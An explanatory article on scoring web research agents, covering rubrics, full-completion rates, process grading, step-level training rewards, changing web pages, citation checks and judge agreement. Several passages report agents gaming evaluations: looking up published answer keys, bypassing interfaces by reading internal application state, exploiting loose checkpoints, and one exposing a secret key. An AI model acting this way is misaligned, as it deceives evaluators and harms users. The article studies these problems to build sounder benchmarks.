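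Agents with nearly the same overall score can differ in depth and breadth. GPT-5.6 Sol, using its own web search, scored 47.8% overall, and Qwen3.8 Max, using a research framework that Huang and colleagues built, scored 47.9%. GPT scored higher on depth (54.0% against 50.4%), while Qwen scored higher on breadth (46.6% against 43.1%). Claude Opus 5 led on both, with 61.9% for depth and 53.1% for breadth.

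The values in the formulas, such as 0.25 and 0.75, look arbitrary, so Huang and colleagues raised and lowered each one separately and ranked their 16 agents again. The rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation to the original order of at least 0.997 for breadth and 0.976 for depth. At most six of the 120 pairs of agents swapped places in any test, and at most two of those pairs had a gap of more than half a percentage point both before and after the swap.

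This test covers only modest changes to one value at a time, and it ranks agents by breadth and depth separately, not by their combined score. It also can't show that the formulas measure the right thing, although they matched experts' ratings more closely than a plain count did. But someone comparing agents over the whole benchmark needn't worry much about whether a value should be 0.25 or 0.40. The choice of formula matters far more for a single report, as the tram chain shows.

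### Checking facts only where there is an answer

A third approach leaves a failed step out of the later scores. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 150 tasks based on popular social media topics. One task asks the agent to list the Chinese universities in the top 100 of the 2026 QS rankings and analyze their strengths and weaknesses. If the agent lists the wrong universities, the analysis is pointless.

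Han and colleagues split each task into subtasks and mark up to three qualities in order, which they call cascade rubrics. The judge first decides whether the report does what the subtask requires, and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0 for instruction following. Factuality is a score from 0 to 1 that depends on checking the report's claims by web search. Rationality, which is 1, 0.5 or 0, measures whether the reasoning makes sense. The overall factuality score is:

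factuality = (i₁f₁ + i₂f₂ + … + iₙfₙ) ÷ (i₁ + i₂ + … + iₙ)

Each i is a subtask's instruction-following score, and each f is its factuality score. When i is 0, the subtask drops out of both the top and bottom of the fraction. A half-completed subtask counts half as much as a complete one. The formula for rationality has the same form.

Suppose the tram question has four subtasks, one for each line and one for the conclusion. The agent's report gives the details of lines A and B and names a cheapest line, so it addresses three of the four subtasks and scores 0.75 for instruction following. Two of those three parts are correct, so its factuality is 0.67. Counting the missing line C as a factual error would lower factuality to 0.50 and penalise the same omission twice.

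Instruction following resembles recall, and factuality resembles precision. As with precision, an agent can raise its factuality by leaving out claims that are wrong. If this agent had left out its wrong conclusion, its factuality would have risen to 1 but its instruction following would have fallen to 0.50, so readers need to see both scores.

For an overall score, Han and colleagues decide how important each subtask is by imagining an answer that fails only that subtask. The subtask is P0, the top priority, if the task's creator would find that answer unhelpful, P1 if the answer would be deficient, and P2 if it would still be acceptable. Judging an imagined answer is more concrete than deciding how many points a criterion deserves.

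Each subtask gets its instruction-following score multiplied by the average of its factuality and rationality. A set of rules then turns the subtask scores into a level from 1 to 4. Apart from a rule for minor subtasks that matter only when several fail together, they are:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4, perfect | Every subtask has full marks |
| 3, acceptable | P0 subtasks average at least 0.5, P1 subtasks average at least 0.7, and no P1 subtask scores 0 |
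| 2, deficient | Anything between levels 1 and 3 |
| 1, unhelpful | P0 subtasks average 0, or P1 subtasks average below 0.3, or both average below 0.5 |

Suppose the tram conclusion is P0 and the lines are P1. The agent's conclusion is false, but it follows from the two lines in the report, so it could get 0 for factuality and 1 for rationality, an average of 0.5. With no credit for line C, the report would be at level 2 rather than level 1, because the wrong conclusion got half marks for its logic.

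The rules don't quite match the definition of P0. A subtask is P0 if failing it alone should make the answer unhelpful. But if a task has two P0 subtasks and a report fully passes one and completely fails the other, the average is 0.5, and the report can still be acceptable. A gate on every P0 subtask would remove this inconsistency.

All 17 systems that Han and colleagues tested averaged below level 3. GPT-5.4 with search tools scored highest, at 2.89. The levels agreed well with users' ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, but the users could see the subtask results when rating, which probably made agreement more likely.

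### Average score and full completion

Han and colleagues also report how often a model met all the criteria for a subtask. With search tools, GPT-5.4 did so on 48% of subtasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 26%. This 22-point gap is larger than the gap on any separate quality, where GPT-5.4 led by 1, 4 and 11 points. Small weaknesses in each quality add up when an answer has to meet every criterion.

The same comparison for whole tasks uses the full-completion rate, the share of tasks on which an answer meets every requirement. On *Mind2Web 2* in June 2025, people averaged a score of 0.79 and fully completed 54% of a sample of 30 tasks. The best agent, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 0.54 and fully completed 28% of the full test set.

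We can also use these pairs of figures to estimate how good the incomplete answers were. If 28% of OpenAI's answers scored 1, the rest must have averaged about 0.36 for the overall average to be 0.54. By the same calculation, people's incomplete answers averaged 0.54. So people finished more tasks and got further on those they didn't finish.

Agents with the same average score can have different full-completion rates. ChatGPT Search, OpenAI's Operator and an open research agent from Hugging Face all averaged 0.26, but they fully completed 6%, 10% and 11% of tasks, respectively. The three were about equally useful to someone who could build on an incomplete answer, but Operator and the Hugging Face agent were somewhat more likely to produce a finished one.

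*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It is a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, based largely on people's real browsing histories. Agents work in a full browser, and the tasks go beyond writing a report. For example, an agent may have to fill in a spreadsheet or keep pages open. Each task has about six equally weighted criteria and no gates. The judge sees screenshots and a record of the agent's actions.

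| Agent, April 2026 | Average score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% |

Sonnet's average is only about seven points higher than the small Qwen model's, but Sonnet completed more than twice as many tasks. Task difficulty matters even more. Opus fully completed 98% of the easy tasks, 72% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones. It still averaged 53.2% on the hard tasks, so someone who saw only that average could easily think it finished about half of them.

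On some hard tasks, dependence between steps can lower a score even without gates. One such task asks the agent to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with game dates, travel and places to stay. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Opus and GPT-5.4 both scored 0 on all tasks of this kind. They often got stuck on the first stage, such as collecting the schedules, and never reached the later ones.

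The full-completion rate on *Odysseys* rose quickly after that. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave the model a terminal, where it writes code to control browsers instead of choosing one click at a time. According to *Microsoft Research Releases Webwright* (2026), this system scored 60.1%, compared with 33.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. The 33.5% matches GPT-5.4's full-completion rate in the table, so the 60.1% is presumably a full-completion rate too.

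Progress on *Mind2Web 2* looks slower. In May 2026, Quest-35B led Wizwand's *Web Navigation on Mind2Web 2* leaderboard with 30.7, ahead of OpenAI Deep Research with 28. Wizwand labels these navigation scores, but OpenAI Deep Research's figure matches its full-completion rate from 2025. The leaderboard has only six entries, so it may reflect who submitted results more than what the best agents could do.

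Full-completion rates are hard to compare between benchmarks because long rubrics, like large tables, are rarely met in full. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, with random failures, would complete 74% of tasks with six criteria but only 17% of tasks with 34. Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. Opus met 69% of the criteria in *Odysseys*. If its failures were random, it would have completed about 11% of tasks, but it completed 44.5%. Much of this clustering arises because some tasks are harder than others.

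Mistakes by the judge can build up in the same way. A human check found that about 99% of the verdicts in *Mind2Web 2* were correct. If a judge made random errors at that rate, a perfect answer with 34 leaves would have only about a 72% chance of being counted as complete, because the judge would have to get every verdict right. One wrong verdict out of 34 would lower a plain average by only three points.

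This may not matter much on shorter rubrics. Jang and colleagues had people mark 120 of Opus's attempts, and their marks matched the model judge's on 92.3% of single criteria and on 92.6% of decisions about whether a whole task was complete. Whole-task agreement may be this high partly because an attempt that fails several criteria remains incomplete even if the judge gets one of them wrong.

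## Should progress missing from the final report count?

Most of the scoring rules so far apply only to the finished report, but an agent also leaves a record of the searches it ran and the pages it opened. Suppose the agent in the tram example opened a page with the length and cost of line C, then left the line out of its report. The report would still score 6 out of 10, the same as if the agent had never looked for a third line.

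### What the report can't show

One reason to grade only the report is that the user receives nothing else. A reader who needs the cost of line C isn't helped by an agent that opened the right page but left the figure out of the report. Good searches can also take different routes. One agent might open a separate page for each line, while another finds all three in a single press release. A criterion such as "opens the region's page on line C" would penalise the second agent, even though its search was quicker.

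The record matters more to someone trying to improve the agent. If no search returned a page on line C, the agent needs better queries. If a search returned one and the agent didn't open it, it needs to choose pages better. If the agent opened the page but left the figures out of its report, the problem is how it keeps track of findings or how it writes.

This table compares four agents on the nine facts about the tram lines. A fact counts as found if the agent opened a page containing it.

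| What the agent did | Facts found | Facts reported | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened pages on all three lines but left out C | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Never looked for line C | 6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Opened all the pages but ran out of steps before writing | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Opened nothing and answered correctly from memory | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With the record, a grader can tell the near miss in the third row from an agent that did nothing, which would also score 0. The grader can also see that the perfect report in the last row involved no research. Bosse and colleagues ran models without search tools to see how well they could do from memory and guesswork alone. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for grading whole research runs, uses the term "High-Score Illusion" for what success rates alone can hide.

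Graders should publish the share of facts found and the report score side by side rather than average them. An average would give 0.50 both to the agent that found every fact but wrote nothing and to the agent that answered perfectly from memory.

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks from the company MiroMind, scores the research process separately. Its judge rates qualities such as breadth of search and efficiency, then compares the research record with the report. It checks whether findings reached the report, which would catch the missing line C, and whether the report's content came from the research, which would catch the answer from memory. Across 13 systems, process quality reliably predicted overall results. MiroMind's own system came first, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison.

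### Checkpoints on the final state

In some tasks, a grader can see unfinished work without reading the record. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules, finding receipts, matching them with bank charges and filling in a form.

When the agent stops, the evaluators check the state of the computer, such as saved files and form entries. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The agent can satisfy them in any order, which allows for different approaches.

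| Agent | Average score | Full completion | Output per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 224,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 37,100 tokens |

The paper concludes that extra computation leads to more partial credit rather than more completed tasks, but comparing Opus with GPT-5.5 suggests otherwise. Opus wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and scored 5.3 points higher on average and 7.6 points higher in full completion. The agents run on different models, so the extra output may not explain either difference.

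Checkpoints of this kind are harder to use for web research, because opening a page on line C leaves nothing for a grader to inspect. An evaluator could ask the agent to save each figure and its source in a table as it works. If the table included line C and the report didn't, the grader would know the search had succeeded. The grader could also mark the table if the agent ran out of steps.

### Marking how the agent worked

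*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) requires intermediate files like this and also grades the agent's procedure. In 33 of its tasks, the agent turns a design from Figma, a program for designing websites and apps, into a working site. Four experienced engineers wrote the agents' instructions and four criteria for grading the procedure, each scored from 1 to 5.

The levels depend on events that a judge can find in the record. For example, an agent can't score above 3 for its handling of colours and fonts unless it collected them in a single file before building the parts of the page.

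Three model judges agreed with one another more on these expert-written criteria than on eight written by a language model, with an average kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.46 on the same 92 runs. The two sets also differed in length and content, so expert authorship may not explain the whole improvement. On single runs, the model judges barely agreed with a human expert, with a kappa of 0.06 for process and 0.08 for the finished site. The expert rated only the finished sites, so the process figure may partly reflect runs in which good procedures led to poor sites.

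Separate criteria show strengths and weaknesses that a total would hide. Google's Gemini agent had the lowest process score of the three agents, 2.80, but the highest score for checking that its site worked, 3.45. It scored only 1.66 for collecting colours and fonts, so a developer would know to improve that first.

Grading agents on this procedure is fair because they received it with the task. Someone who asks about tram lines doesn't prescribe a procedure, so a process criterion for that question should cover only what any sound search must do. The agent that read three pages and the one that found the press release would both meet the criterion "Opened a page that gives the cost of line C."

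### Searching the record for mistakes

An evaluator can also look for mistakes in the record, which requires fewer assumptions about the right route. Bosse and colleagues read many records by hand and listed 15 kinds of failure. They trusted a model judge to recognise only three of them:

- **Invention:** the agent searches for something that has no basis in its record so far.
- **Repetition:** the agent makes a search or opens a page that it has already tried.
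- **Forgetting:** the agent overlooks something it has already found, for example by searching for an article when it has the link.

The judge checked one step at a time for one kind of failure. When given a whole record and asked to list any issues, it raised many false alarms and missed most of the real failures. Checking every step separately cost more than running the agents, so Bosse and colleagues examined only 16 to 32 records for each of six models. The table shows how often four of these models, all now old, made each kind of failure.

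| Model | Invention | Repetition | Forgetting | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1% | 19.8% | 9.0% | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.8 |

DeepSeek R1's low rate of repetition may only mean that it stopped early, since a four-step run offers few chances to repeat anything.

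Forgetting was the strongest predictor of a low score, but the three rates together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores. A record without these mistakes is therefore weak evidence of a good answer. *MiroEval* may show a stronger link because it compares whole systems, and averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of luck in single runs.

The forgetting check examines only searches and page visits, so it would also miss the simplest version of the tram failure, in which an agent opens the page on line C and then goes straight on to write a report that leaves the line out. It would catch an agent that opened the page and later searched for a third line again.

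### Credit for single steps in training

Developers can also use the record to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average across the attempts, then gives every step in the attempt the same credit.

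If the reward depends only on the report, the tram agent gets no credit for opening the page on line C. Rewarding a good report also reinforces any pointless searches that preceded it. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, add a reward for search behaviour when training on questions with short answers. It works like this:

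1. The agent attempts a question eight times. A separate language model compares the most accurate attempt with the least accurate and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria for what the better search did differently. Its instructions forbid criteria that check facts in the answer, because the main reward already does that.
2. The system keeps a draft only if it distinguishes between the attempts and doesn't tend to favour wrong answers.
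3. Once eight drafts have accumulated, the language model merges similar ones into general criteria. The most used criterion asks the agent to identify the right person or thing by its standard name before searching for details about it.
4. A judge compares pairs of attempts on two of the general criteria. The system multiplies the resulting score by 0.1 and adds it to the reward for the answer.

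On the tram question, this kind of criterion could favour attempts that looked for a full list of new lines before researching each one, but it could not test whether the agent had the right cost for line C.

Average accuracy on four question sets rose from 56.9% with GRPO to 61.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The gains were 4.0 points for a smaller model and 2.0 for a larger one. Gains were nearly the same under a judge that came from another company and had no part in the training.

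The share of groups in which every attempt got the same reward also fell, from 40.7% to 23.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This drop is weak evidence on its own, because adding random numbers to the rewards would also lower the share. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but it was measured on short answers and may not carry over to reports.

In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents that write reports. They use the report's rubric to work out which research steps supplied evidence for each criterion. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with each criterion and with the evidence already found for that criterion. Strong new evidence earns 0.5, partial new evidence earns 0.2, and a repeat earns nothing. A step can earn at most 1 in total.

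The search that returned the page also gets the page's credit. If a search result contains useful evidence but the agent never opens the page, the search earns 0.1 for each criterion that the evidence supports. Here is how this could work for line C, with separate criteria for its name, length and cost:

| Step | Credit for the step |
|---|---|
| Searches for new tram lines and gets links to two pages on line C | 1, passed back from the next step |
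| Opens one page and finds the name, length and cost | 3 × 0.5, capped at 1 |
| Opens the other page and finds the same facts | 0 |
| Writes a report without line C | None, only the reward for the report |

The training program compares each step's credit with the average for all research steps in the group, then adds the result to the usual credit for the report. So the agent gets credit for finding line C, even though leaving it out of the report lowers the report's reward.

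With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7 out of 100 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 when trained with GRPO on the same data for the same number of steps. Its score on the benchmark of Sharma and colleagues rose from 46.8 to 50.3.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the average loss on three of the benchmarks:

| Part removed | Change in score |
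|---|---|
| All credit for single steps | −3.5 |
| The memory of evidence already found | −3.0 |
| The report's reward, for research steps only | −2.3 |

Without the memory, step credit was worth only half a point. Nearly all of the benefit came from recognising which evidence was new.

### Does this reward activity instead of results?

An agent that earns credit for research steps could learn to take more of them without improving its answers. If it earned a point for every relevant page, it would get ten points for ten pages that repeat the cost of line C. Under the rule of Zhu and colleagues, only the first page would earn credit. The other nine would count against the agent because their credit would be below the group's average.

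Their agent did learn to take fewer steps, with its average falling from 13.2 to 7.8 during training. With a limit of eight research steps, it scored 67.7 on their own test questions, while the GRPO agent's best score at any limit was 66.4, with twelve steps. The runs got shorter even though 5% of the report reward, for both agents, depended on making more tool calls, up to a cap. That incentive was evidently too small to keep the runs long.

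Liu and colleagues limit the risk by giving search behaviour little weight. This behaviour can change the difference between two attempts' rewards by at most 0.1, while a fully correct answer earns 1. Larger weights made the agent less accurate, though it still did better than with GRPO alone.

The protection is weaker when every attempt is wrong, because search behaviour then determines which attempts the training reinforces. The test for new criteria is also lenient, since it rejects a criterion whose scores correlate negatively with correct answers but can pass one with no correlation. However, the system gives priority to the criterion with the strongest correlation so far.

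In an evaluation, keeping the scores separate is a simpler safeguard. Gupta and Chandwani do this, so a careful procedure can't make up for a poor website. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, activity earns no credit unless it changes the final state, but an agent can still exploit a loose checkpoint. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route could pass. The benchmark's builders searched for such loopholes by hand, with tests written by a coding agent, and in trial runs. They also looked for correct work that lost credit because of harmless formatting differences.

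Even a thorough check of the final state can miss how an agent reached it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for example by reading data directly from an application's internal state. In another case, an agent published a code repository as requested but exposed a secret key inside it.

An agent can also break rules without this showing in its report. Li and colleagues forbid agents from consulting the expert article behind each rubric, but it may not be clear from the report whether an agent did. Unless the evaluator can block the article, enforcing that rule means checking which pages the agent opened.

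## How are facts checked when web pages change?

A stored answer can go out of date. The tram rubric takes line C's cost, €200 million, from the region's accounts of 1 March. If the region adds a late bill of €60 million on 1 September, line C's cost rises to €26 million per kilometre, and line B, at €25 million, becomes the cheapest. An agent that finds the new accounts and reports them correctly then loses the points for line C's cost and for the conclusion, and scores 8 out of 10, while an agent that copies the old figures scores 10.

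Changing web pages affect many research tasks. In *Mind2Web 2*, for example, 57 of the 130 tasks explicitly involve relative dates or facts that change often, such as prices. Evaluators can give agents a saved copy of the web, check claims against live pages, or fix the date that a question refers to.

### Freezing the web

Bosse and colleagues built RetroSearch, a search tool that imitates Google but returns only saved pages. When an agent makes a search, RetroSearch does the following:

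1. It sends the query to a live service that returns Google's results.
2. It looks for each result among its saved pages and in public web archives, and drops any page it can't find.
3. A language model writes a new preview of each remaining page from the saved text.
4. The agent gets the results in Google's usual format and can open the saved pages.

To collect those pages in advance, a program searched for background information on each task, used it to generate more specific searches, and saved what it found. The median collection had about 10,000 pages for tasks that involve checking whether a claim is true, and about 111,000 for tasks that involve finding evidence on a topic. Bosse and colleagues avoided using an agent for this work because the collection might then suit agents that search in a similar way.

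They ran 11 models on both the live web and the saved one. These are five of the average scores, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Live web | Saved web |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on the saved web, and the average drop across all 11 was 0.03. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, though Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to joint first. Each model attempted each task only twice in each setting, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

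Gaps in the collection can also make scores too low or too high. Every agent fails if the page with the answer is missing, while the task becomes too easy if a misleading page is missing. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to prevent, because a builder can predict how an agent would find the right answer but not all the ways it could go wrong.

RetroSearch isn't completely frozen either, since a live search still determines which saved pages appear and in what order. Chen (2026) points out that commercial search services don't disclose their ranking methods, which may change over time. In Chen's tests on a fixed set of documents, a better search method doubled some agents' accuracy. *BrowseComp-Plus*, the benchmark from that work, replaces live search with a curated collection of documents so that evaluators can keep the search method fixed too.

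In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues gave seven models a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 July 2026, while the other nine agents used their own search. One model, Qwen3.8 Max, took part both ways, scoring 47.9% with the saved Wikipedia and 36.5% with its own search. The higher score could be due to the fixed research procedure that came with the saved version, or to the criteria, which all came from Wikipedia. Still, the gap shows that a score from a frozen setup shouldn't be compared directly with one from the live web.

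Freezing also limits what an evaluator can test. Commercial research agents come with their own search tools, so Bosse and colleagues couldn't connect them to RetroSearch. A saved page can't show whether a hotel has a room free on a certain date. Newer models are also trained on newer text, so one trained after September might give €260 million for line C even if the figure on every saved page is €200 million. Evaluators therefore have to update the saved pages from time to time.

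### Checking the cited page

A rubric can instead describe what must be true of an answer without storing the answer. For line C, the criterion might be "gives the line's cost, and the cited page gives the same cost". It would work before and after the September bill.

The judge in *Mind2Web 2* checks facts with two tools that use a language model. The Extractor pulls items such as names, prices and links out of the report. The Verifier then compares a claim with the text and a screenshot of the page cited for it. In the furniture task, for example, it can check the price of whichever wardrobe the agent chose.

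The marking program for Perplexity's *WANDR*, a benchmark for research that produces large sets of records, similarly fetches the pages an agent submits, matches different names for the same thing, removes duplicates and judges what is left. Each marking run requires paid page fetches and model calls. Perplexity warns that running the full benchmark on agents from six providers can be very expensive, whereas checking answers against a stored key costs little.

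This check covers only the claims a report makes, so it can't reveal that line C is missing. The evaluator still has to know that there were three lines. *Mind2Web 2* avoids requests to "list all" of something or find the "cheapest" unless a fixed set of sources can settle them. It also assumes that a single page can support each claim, so the tram conclusion would need separate checks of the lengths and costs, followed by a calculation.

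The timing of the check matters too. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVERYDAY BENCH*, tested agents on 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as choosing products and planning trips. They kept one set of answers and marked it three times:

| When marked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Soon after the run | 68.98% |
| 20 days later | 63.01% |
| 30 days later | 61.42% |

Random variation in the judge is unlikely to explain the fall, because five markings of another set of answers differed by less than one point. New answers written 30 days apart and marked promptly showed no general decline. So the scores fell mainly because the web had changed.

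The lower score is useful to someone about to act on an old answer, since an expired price won't help them. But comparing an agent marked today with one marked last month would be unfair. To avoid this, evaluators can mark all the agents at the same time, or save each page when an agent reads it. *DUET* (2026), a system that develops agents and their graders together, gives the grader the full text of every page the agent read. With such a record, a report that correctly gave €200 million in August wouldn't lose marks if graded in October.

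### Putting a date on the question

The September bill can't change the answer to "What did line C cost, according to the accounts of 1 March?" Some questions in Bosse and colleagues' benchmark have similar limits, such as covering only stock market flotations from 1980 to 2024. Information about a past period can still be revised, so a careful writer also specifies the date of the source.

This is the easiest remedy, but most people want the latest figure. An agent that reports €260 million would lose the point even though its answer is more useful. A fairer criterion could accept either figure if the report cites the accounts it comes from.

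*Mind2Web 2* excludes facts that change within a very short time, such as exchange rates. The plan is to review its tasks periodically and to update or replace those that website changes have made much easier, much harder or impossible.

Correcting the answer key can create a new error if the evaluator regrades old reports. If €260 million is the only accepted cost, a June report that was correct when written would now lose points. The key should keep both figures, with the dates when each applied, and the grader should use the one that was current when the agent did its research.

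One rubric can combine these methods. For example, a stored figure is enough for the length of a tram line, which rarely changes after the line opens, but a ticket price may need a live check.

### True, supported and well sourced

A claim can be true without support from the page cited for it, or supported by that page and still be false. Whether the source is good enough is a separate matter. Suppose that a report says "Line C cost €200 million":

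| When written, and page cited | Is it true? | Does the page support it? | Is the source good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, the region's accounts for line C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| June, the region's accounts for line A | Yes | No | Yes, but for a different line |
| June, an anonymous blog that gives the figure | Yes | Yes | No |
| October, an official page that still gives the old cost | No | Yes | Official but out of date |

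An evaluator who checks only for a match with the stored answer would accept the first three rows, and one who checks only for support would accept all but the second. Bosse and colleagues require all three conditions when a task asks for a published number. Most other schemes check only some of them or check them separately.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of why models fail to use evidence they have found, checks whether an answer is correct separately from whether its citations support it. Its marking program compares each citation with what the reply says, not with the correct answer, so a wrong cost can pass the citation check if the cited page gives the same wrong cost. The program also requires any quotation to match the saved page exactly.

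An exact quotation may still be poor evidence. For example, a quotation that the region "expected line C to cost €200 million" doesn't show what the line finally cost. *VADE* (2026), a system for building research tasks from professional sources, therefore checks separately whether a quotation exists and whether it supports the claim.

*Mind2Web 2* doesn't judge the credibility of sources, so the blog in the table would pass. *DUET* tells its grader to check that the figures appear in the cited sources and that those sources are authoritative. *SourceBench* grades the sources themselves on qualities such as authority, accountability and freshness. The old official page would presumably score high on authority but low on freshness.

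### When a claim goes beyond its source

Huang, Wang and colleagues measured how common these faults are. Each of their tasks has about four parts, such as a table or a written recommendation, and a judge scores each part from 1 to 5. The judge sees the results of the page checks and of programs that check details such as arithmetic. A task passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

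Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%), the best pass rate. Across all 23 combinations of model and software, 32.30% of attempts passed. These rates depend heavily on the pass mark. Opus would have passed 86% of tasks with a mark of 75%, and 12% with a mark of 95%. One of the two Claude models came first at every pass mark tested.

For each part that scored below 5, Huang, Wang and colleagues had a language model assign one cause for the lost points. They compared four high-scoring setups with six cheap ones. The table shows faults per 100 parts for the three causes that involve a mismatch with the cited page.

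| Fault | High-scoring agents | Cheap agents |
|---|---|---|
| The claim says more than the page | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| The value isn't on the page | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| The page gives a different value | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The strong agents most often lost points for claims that went beyond their source. This came just ahead of failing to report something useful that the agent had looked into, at 9.0. For example, when a bookshop wanted sourced ideas for attracting newsletter subscribers, Claude Opus 5.5 suggested rewarding referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the thank-you. A tram report would make the same mistake if its source said that line C reused an old railway and the report added that this saved €80 million.

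The cheap agents did this less often, which seems odd. One reason may be that each part could have only one recorded cause. If a cheap agent's table had both missing entries and an exaggerated claim, the missing entries might be the only fault counted.

The strong agents usually lost only one of the five points for that part when they exaggerated, and a task could still pass. *Mind2Web 2* is stricter, because an unsupported claim can remove all the credit for the item it belongs to. Losing one point seems fairer when the main claim is sound and the extra detail matters little. The stricter rule makes more sense if the unsupported detail is the amount the reader will have to pay.

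The page checks can also be wrong. When Huang, Wang and colleagues planted 472 citation errors, their judge detected 91% of them but wrongly flagged 12% of unaltered claims.

### Conflicting sources and hidden text

Pages that disagree can confuse even a human checker. In one *Mind2Web 2* answer, an agent gave the year 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. A human checker relied on the second page and marked the answer wrong. The judge had marked it right because the benchmark's rule required only one supporting page. This rule is simple, but it lets an agent rely on whichever page supports its answer.

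Two pages can give different figures and both be right. For example, one might give €200 million for line C and another €230 million including vehicles. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark about misleading evidence, counts two statements as contradictory only if they concern the same things, the same period and the same conditions.

*DRNOISE* tests agents on pairs of tasks with the same question and the same truthful documents. One task in each pair also includes a false summary that gives a different answer. Comparing an agent's results on the two tasks shows how much the summary misled it. The builders wrote the documents by hand and checked that two separate sets of records led to the same correct answer.

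They also point out that rejecting a false answer can take less evidence than finding the right one. An agent might show that line B wasn't the cheapest by finding one cheaper line, but it would need figures for every line to name the cheapest. A rubric for live research could give separate credit for noticing a conflict and for resolving it.

Sometimes the evidence is on the page but missing from the text the grader receives. A human check of *Mind2Web 2* found seven wrong verdicts, four of them because the supporting text was in a collapsed section that the automatic fetch had missed. An agent that opened the section and read the cost of line C would lose the point despite giving a good citation.

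Pages can also be unavailable when the grader tries to open them. Huang, Wang and colleagues then label the claim "unverified" instead of treating it as false. *WANDR* likewise distinguishes a score of zero from a failure of the marking program. Saving the pages during the agent's run would help with both problems, as long as the saved copies include any sections that the agent opened.

### When an agent finds the answer key

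An agent with web access may find the benchmark's questions and correct answers online. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of them. They found agents looking up published answers instead of working on the tasks.

The simplest safeguard is to publish less. Bosse and colleagues released only eight of their 89 tasks, as samples. *Mind2Web 2* publishes all its questions but releases the marking programs for only ten, so participants send in their answers to the other 120 for marking. Withholding the programs also makes it harder for developers to train an agent on the judge's verdicts.

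Evaluators can also block the pages that contain the answers. In about a quarter of Bosse and colleagues' tasks, agents must reproduce research that is already online, so the researchers block the original source. They couldn't block pages for commercial agents, so those agents attempted only 66 of the tasks. Copies of a blocked page may remain elsewhere, so checking the logs is still worthwhile.

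Keeping the answers private makes mistakes harder to find, though. People outside the project can't point out that the figure for line C changed in September if they can't see that the answer key lists €200 million.

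## Do model judges apply criteria as experts would?

A rubric with clear criteria, sensible weights and an up-to-date answer key still produces wrong scores if the judge gives wrong verdicts. To measure how often this happens, researchers have people grade the same reports against the same criteria as the judge. Reported agreement ranges from moderate to 99%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers counted agreement and what they asked people to do.

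### Three measures of agreement

Suppose an expert and a model judge each give a verdict on the same 100 criteria:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: met** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Expert: not met** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

*Raw agreement*, the share of verdicts that match, is 86% here, only six points above the 80% a judge would get by marking every criterion as met without reading the report.

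*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The expert ticks 80% of the criteria and the judge ticks 86%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would tick the same criterion 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of the time and both would reject it 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8% of the time, for a total of 71.6%. So:

kappa = (0.86 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716) = 0.51

The judge gets about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The judge that ticks everything gets 0.

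*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, taking the expert's grades as correct. This judge recognised 76 of the 80 met criteria (95%) but only 10 of the 20 unmet ones (50%), which gives 72.5%. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score 50%. Kappa can also compare two people or two judges, because it doesn't assume that either grader is right.

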